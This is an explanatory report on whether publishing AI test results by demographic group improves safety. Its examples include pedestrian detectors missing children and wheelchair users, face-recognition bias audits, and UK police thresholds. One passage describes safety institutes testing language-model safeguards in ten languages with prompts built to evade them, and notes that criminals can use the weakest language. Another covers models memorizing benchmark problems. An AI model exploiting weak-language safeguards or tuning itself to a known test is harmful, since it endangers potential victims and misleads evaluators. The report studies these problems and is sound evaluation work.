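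Adding boxes to the crash form would be cheap, but it would take years to collect enough data to draw conclusions. Companies reported only 218 crashes with injuries nationwide between 2021 and June 2026. Suppose two of those would have involved wheelchair users if they faced average risk. If the cars were twice as dangerous to wheelchair users, we would expect four such crashes, but about a quarter of the time there would be two or fewer by chance. Finding out sooner requires testing how well the software detects different people.

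### Tests of pedestrian detection

Researchers have tested whether software that finds pedestrians in photographs misses some groups more often than others. In 2019 Martim Brandão examined 24 leading detectors and found that all of them missed children more often than adults. A team that included Jie Zhang of King's College London first released the best-known study in 2023. They took 8,311 street images from existing driving datasets and labelled the pedestrians by hand, producing 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for sex and 3,513 for skin tone, which is often impossible to judge when a person is far away and wearing a coat. They then ran eight detectors on the images and compared the share of each group that the software missed.

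The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. In the first version of the study, they also missed people with darker skin about 7.5 points more often than people with lighter skin, while the difference between men and women was only about one point. The revised version emphasized age most and added that the gap between men and women became significant at night.

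One objection is that the team tested research models rather than the software in cars on the road. Each detector had to find a pedestrian in a single photograph. A Waymo car combines several cameras with radar and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses, and it can follow a person over many images. If it misses a child in one image, it may detect the child in the next, well before it has to brake. Zhang answered that carmakers usually build on the same kinds of open-source models, so their software probably has the same biases, but outsiders cannot check because companies don't release it.

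The objection is stronger for skin tone than for age. Lidar supplies its own light and relies on shape and distance, so it should be much less sensitive to skin colour than a camera. Children are harder to detect partly because they are small, and a small person also reflects fewer laser pulses and is more easily hidden by a parked car. A company could reasonably say that its detector does as well for children as for other objects of that size, but parents would still want to know how often it misses a child.

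In 2024, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake tested a newer type of detector on photographs and in a driving simulator. They found that fog, darkness, distance and the mix of people in the scene affected the results for different groups, so part of a measured gap between groups may come from the conditions in the photographs.

There is much less evidence about disability. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a design research centre in Toronto, tested early models for guiding cars through junctions using the case of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven on and hit her. After developers trained the models on more images of wheelchair users, they made the same mistake with greater confidence, presumably because most people in those images moved forwards. This was an informal trial of immature software, so it can't show how today's cars would behave. But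 it does show that an average score for wheelchair users could hide poor results for those who move in unusual ways.

Regulators can require tests with different kinds of pedestrian. In 2024 the federal road safety agency adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars. Its track tests use adult and child-sized dummies, but none in a wheelchair.

### Using the power to refuse

California's regulators have got answers when they made specific requests. On 1 May 2026, while Waymo was waiting for approval to expand, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked how the company kept unaccompanied children out of its cars. They had the answer on 15 May. The senators who wrote to toy companies about children's safety had no permit to withhold, and had to write to Miko again for details it had left out.

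The power to suspend a permit also discourages companies from hiding information, because they risk far more than a New York company that fails to publish its hiring audit. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the victim 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained the permit, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the taxi business.

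Until this year the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act over smaller problems. The April rules let it limit a company's fleet, hours, area or types of road instead. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. If the DMV is willing to do that to the largest company in the business, it could surely obtain a table of detection rates.

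The lack of such a table therefore has more to do with what the regulators have chosen to require than with what they can enforce. But withholding permission has drawbacks, including for disabled people. If the CPUC had delayed Waymo's expansion until it received good data on wheelchair access, blind passengers in the new areas would have had to wait longer for the service. The CPUC could avoid this by approving the service and making the data a condition of keeping the permit, which companies must renew every three years anyway.

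The DMV could require companies to run their pedestrian detection software on recordings of children, wheelchair users and other groups, and to publish the share of each group it misses at each distance. If the software misses about 1% of wheelchair users, a company would need recordings of roughly 1,500 wheelchair users to measure that rate to within half a percentage point. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the autumn of 2025, so it may well have enough footage already. Disability groups could help choose the test cases, including people who push their wheelchairs backwards.

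## Whether testing by group makes systems safer for everyone

Publishing how often self-driving cars miss wheelchair users would do little good unless it led companies to build better detectors. Supporters of publishing results by group expect that it would, and some argue that fixing a weakness for one group also protects everyone else. Critics expect companies to improve the published figure and neglect other safety problems. The best evidence comes from face-analysis software, because researchers tested the same products before and after publishing the results.

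### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran their Gender Shades test on programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Gizmodo reported that IBM's and Megvii's programs misjudged the sex of more than a third of darker-skinned women but of fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* gives Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women as 20.8%. The researchers sent their findings to the companies that December and published them in February 2018, naming the companies.

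That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies that Gender Shades had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

Error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
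| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

These changes are far too large to be due to chance, since the test included about 270 darker-skinned women. The systems also didn't become less accurate for other people. Each named company's overall error rate fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, and the rate for lighter-skinned men did not rise. Because the photographs were the same, poor lighting can't have been the main reason for the original errors. The companies fixed much of the problem quickly. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two took about six months.

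The audit almost certainly prompted some of the improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't show how much would have happened anyway. Nobody tested those two companies in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose them at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first study.

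A lower error rate also does not show that anyone became safer. A company can get better at guessing a person's sex without getting better at recognising who they are. The search for better data also led IBM to build a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. In June 2020, during protests over racism in policing, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused sales to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. For people worried about wrongful arrest, those decisions may have mattered more than the new versions.

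### Face recognition since then

In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Asian or two African American people than two white people. According to *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), NIST has published results by group ever since, yet most of the algorithms that companies submit still have such gaps. One algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

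NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that these false matches happen even with excellent photographs. It gives one possible cause as too few faces from a group in the training data. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms make few false matches on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation. Years of public results have not removed the gaps, but without those results buyers couldn't tell which algorithms have the smallest gaps.

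In Britain, police search about 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and a *threshold* sets how high the score must be before an officer sees the photograph. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers. At a threshold of 0.8, these shares of searches for people who were not in the database still produced a match:

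| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The test included only 60 Black women, with several photographs of each, so a few women with many lookalikes could account for much of the last figure. But the gap between Black and white people is much too large to dismiss.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the results became public. The chiefs ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches must have been wrong, but nobody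 has published how many were right.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay disappointing. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the government had already bought a replacement algorithm when it published the results that December, and it also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Testing by group therefore helped to identify the problem, but while the results were private, the police chose to get more leads rather than narrow the gap between groups. The inspectors published their report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, says they found that the software was still more likely to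 flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly and that some investigators didn't know a match was not evidence.

The Home Office says the replacement can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Newer software for live cameras also looks better at some settings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found no significant differences at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used. But only three of the volunteers triggered a false alert at that setting, too few to compare groups, so whether the software is equitable there seems unresolved. At 50, the differences were significant, and the worst-affected group's rate of false alerts exceeded the 1 in 1,000 that police guidance suggests as a limit. A buyer who sees only the result at 55 could lower the threshold to 50 without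 knowing about these differences.

### When a weakness in one language affects everyone

Supporters' broadest claim is that a weakness that affects one group can endanger all users. The best test of this claim so far comes from a network of government AI safety institutes and similar bodies. In early 2025, Singapore led members from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom in testing whether language models' safeguards work equally well in different languages.

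The institutes tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent crime, other crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with prompts designed to get around the safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers graded the answers.

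The safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and the difference depended on the language and the type of harm. The language model's grades were also less reliable in some languages than in others, so a developer that relies on automated grading might miss the worst gaps. Later in 2025 the network ran another multilingual exercise on AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions.

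These results support the claim when the weakness is in a safeguard against helping criminals. Such a safeguard protects the criminals' victims, who may speak any language, and a criminal can use whichever language works. Averages are especially misleading here. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in nine languages and 80% in a tenth, its average is 97%, but the public's protection is closer to 80%. A developer that tested the tenth language and fixed the safeguard would make everybody safer, including people who don't speak that language.

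The argument doesn't extend to every gap. Software that misunderstands Black speakers harms them and the people who rely on the transcripts, but it puts nobody else in danger. The joint exercise also can't show that publishing results leads to stronger safeguards, because its main purpose was to improve testing methods and the institutes didn't retest updated versions of the two models. Publishing precise results about a weak safeguard before it is fixed could help attackers. Gender Shades offers a sensible precedent, because it gave the companies seven weeks' notice before naming them.

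### Crash-test dummies

Car safety is the critics' best counterexample. American women's groups and safety campaigners have spent years demanding female crash-test dummies, because the standard dummy has the build of an average man. Yet the difference between women's and men's death rates narrowed before the government met their main demand.

In 2022 researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimated how much likelier a woman in a front seat is to die than a man in a similar crash:

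| Model years of car | Women's additional risk of death |
|---|---|
| 1960–2009 | 18.3% |
| 2010–2020 | 6.3% |
| 2015–2020 | 2.9% |

The last estimate is the least certain because fewer people had died in such new cars. The true gap could be zero or considerably larger than 2.9%, but the overall trend is clear. The researchers linked the trend to better airbags and seat belts, which carmakers fitted for everyone.

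Since the early 2000s, federal airbag tests have included a dummy the size of a very small woman, in the driver's seat as well as the passenger's. Campaigners want a female driver dummy in the frontal crash test behind the government's star ratings, which still uses a male one. The gap narrowed without that change, but because the airbag tests were using a female dummy, the narrowing doesn't show that female dummies made no difference.

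Campaigners reply that deaths are only part of the problem. In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that women were still about twice as likely as men to suffer a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, in comparable frontal crashes. Campaigners also object that the existing female dummy is largely a scaled-down male dummy and represents only the smallest 5% of women. A change in average death rates can't show whether a dummy with a woman's pelvis and legs would improve protection for those parts.

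In November 2025 the Transportation Department released the design of a more realistic female dummy, the THOR-05F. Companies could then build and use it, but at the end of 2025 no rule required it in the driver's seat for the star ratings. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the She DRIVES Act, would have required NHTSA to adopt more advanced dummies, including female ones.

The history of car safety therefore gives good reason not to assume that every group needs its own test before its members can benefit. Results by group are still useful, though, since NHTSA could not have shown that the gap had narrowed without records of deaths by sex.

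### Tuning to the published test

A company that knows the test can improve its score without improving the product as much. The clearest evidence again comes from car safety. In 2012 the Insurance Institute introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass. Four years later, the institute ran the same kind of crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating. The test had made drivers safer, but most of these manufacturers had done less to protect front passengers.

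There is similar evidence for language models. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems to match a well-known public test. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this.

The evidence on tests of group differences is much thinner. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky, 2024) argues that ranking models by a single fairness score encourages companies to game it. For example, a developer who reduces a model's vulgar language score as far as possible may stop the model from using words that a minority has reclaimed, which works against people the measure was supposed to protect. The paper also points out that BBQ, the stereotype test in many system cards, uses multiple-choice questions, and that a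 model's answers to these may not predict what it writes freely. These are good reasons to expect a problem, but the paper doesn't measure how often it occurs.

Gender Shades can't settle the matter either. No company had received the photographs from the researchers before the 2018 retest, but Gender Shades described how to assemble them, so a company could have built a copy and trained its software to do well on it. IBM did test itself on a copy and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. The figures seem to differ mainly because IBM counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, rather than because it tuned the software to the test. Either way, without an outside test the public would have had a false impression of the software's accuracy.

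A tester can make it harder to tune a system to the test by keeping the questions secret and changing them regularly. NIST tests with photographs that developers never see. Interest groups can publish the scores and a few sample questions without publishing the whole test.

### Closing a gap by making others worse off

If a system is right for 98% of one group and 90% of another, a developer can close the gap by making it right for 88% of both. Wang and colleagues call this *levelling down*. Nobody benefits, but a report that gave only the size of the gap would make it look like progress.

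Methods that force a model's results to be more equal across groups can make it less accurate for everyone. In 2022 Dominik Zietlow and colleagues tested existing methods for making image classifiers fairer and found that they narrowed gaps by reducing accuracy for every group, with the largest losses for the groups that had done best. Haoran Zhang and colleagues found much the same that year in software that reads chest X-rays. The companies in Gender Shades seem to have relied mainly on better training data instead, and their products improved overall.

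These were laboratory studies, so they don't show how often companies level down in products they sell, and there seems to be no systematic evidence on that. The British police case is close to an example. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the laboratory's test, but the software then found the right person in only 92% of searches, compared with nearly 100% when it had no threshold. The change also opened a new gap between groups, as the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. The higher threshold traded one kind of safety for another, because it protected innocent people of every group from false suspicion, but missed matches may leave victims' cases unsolved. Upstart and its monitor faced a similar trade-off when they disagreed over how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap in loan approvals.

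Two groups sometimes want opposite things from the same system. Wang and colleagues describe software that captions photographs. Some blind people want captions to mention whether a person appears to be a man or a woman, because this helps them follow social situations. Transgender and non-binary people may object to software guessing their gender. No single fairness score can satisfy both groups, so the developer has to decide whose concern matters more or let users choose.

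Publishing each group's raw score before and after a change, as well as the gap between groups, would expose levelling down. A regulator could also refuse to count a smaller gap as an improvement unless the worst-off group's score had risen.

### Taking effort from other safety work

Critics argue that testing for one group leaves less time to look for dangers to everyone. There appears to be no direct evidence for or against this. Developers don't publish how many hours their staff spend on each evaluation, and no study has compared companies' other safety work before and after they began reporting by group.

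Breaking down an existing test's results costs little, but the joint multilingual exercise needed thousands of new translations and reviewers who could read them. A developer with a fixed budget might have to give up something else to run a test like that. But group testing and other safety work can overlap, as when a developer checks whether a model helps with violent crime in Telugu.

Reuel and colleagues found that reports on bias became less detailed after 2022. This gives the critics little support, because the reports don't show how developers' staff spent their time. If developers had moved staff from bias to graver dangers, that would suggest that the two compete.

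### A study that could settle the matter

Gender Shades lacked a first measurement of the companies it didn't name and a random choice of which companies to name. A better study would start by testing about 120 comparable products, such as speech recognition or hiring software, with questions that no developer has seen. The researchers would then divide the products at random into three sets:

- For 40 products, they publish the results by group and name the company.
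- For 40, they give the company its results by group in private.
- For 40, they publish only the overall score.

If they found a fault that puts people in serious danger, they would need to tell the company immediately, whichever set its product was in. After a year they would retest every product with both the original questions and new ones. If changes in the worst-off group's error rate typically vary by about eight points between products, having 40 products in each set would give them about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the sets in how much that rate fell.

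If that rate falls by ten points where the researchers published group results, three where they shared them privately, and two where they published only the overall score, publishing group results would account for most of the improvement. If the ten-point fall shrinks to four on the new questions, companies tuned their products to the test. If the gap closes because other groups' error rates rise, companies equalised the results by making their products worse for those groups. The researchers would also run unrelated safety tests and ask companies to record staff hours, to find out whether other safety work suffered. Companies in the other two sets might react to their rivals' bad publicity, which would make publication look less effective than it is. Randomising whole markets instead of single products would reduce this problem but require a larger study.

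There are too few leading language models to randomise, but researchers could randomise languages instead. They could test each model's accuracy in 40 languages, publish the scores for 20 chosen at random, and keep the other 20 secret for a year. If accuracy rises by six points in the languages with published scores and by one point in the others, publishing the scores influenced where developers put their effort. If accuracy falls in the languages with secret scores, some of that effort harmed the people who speak them.
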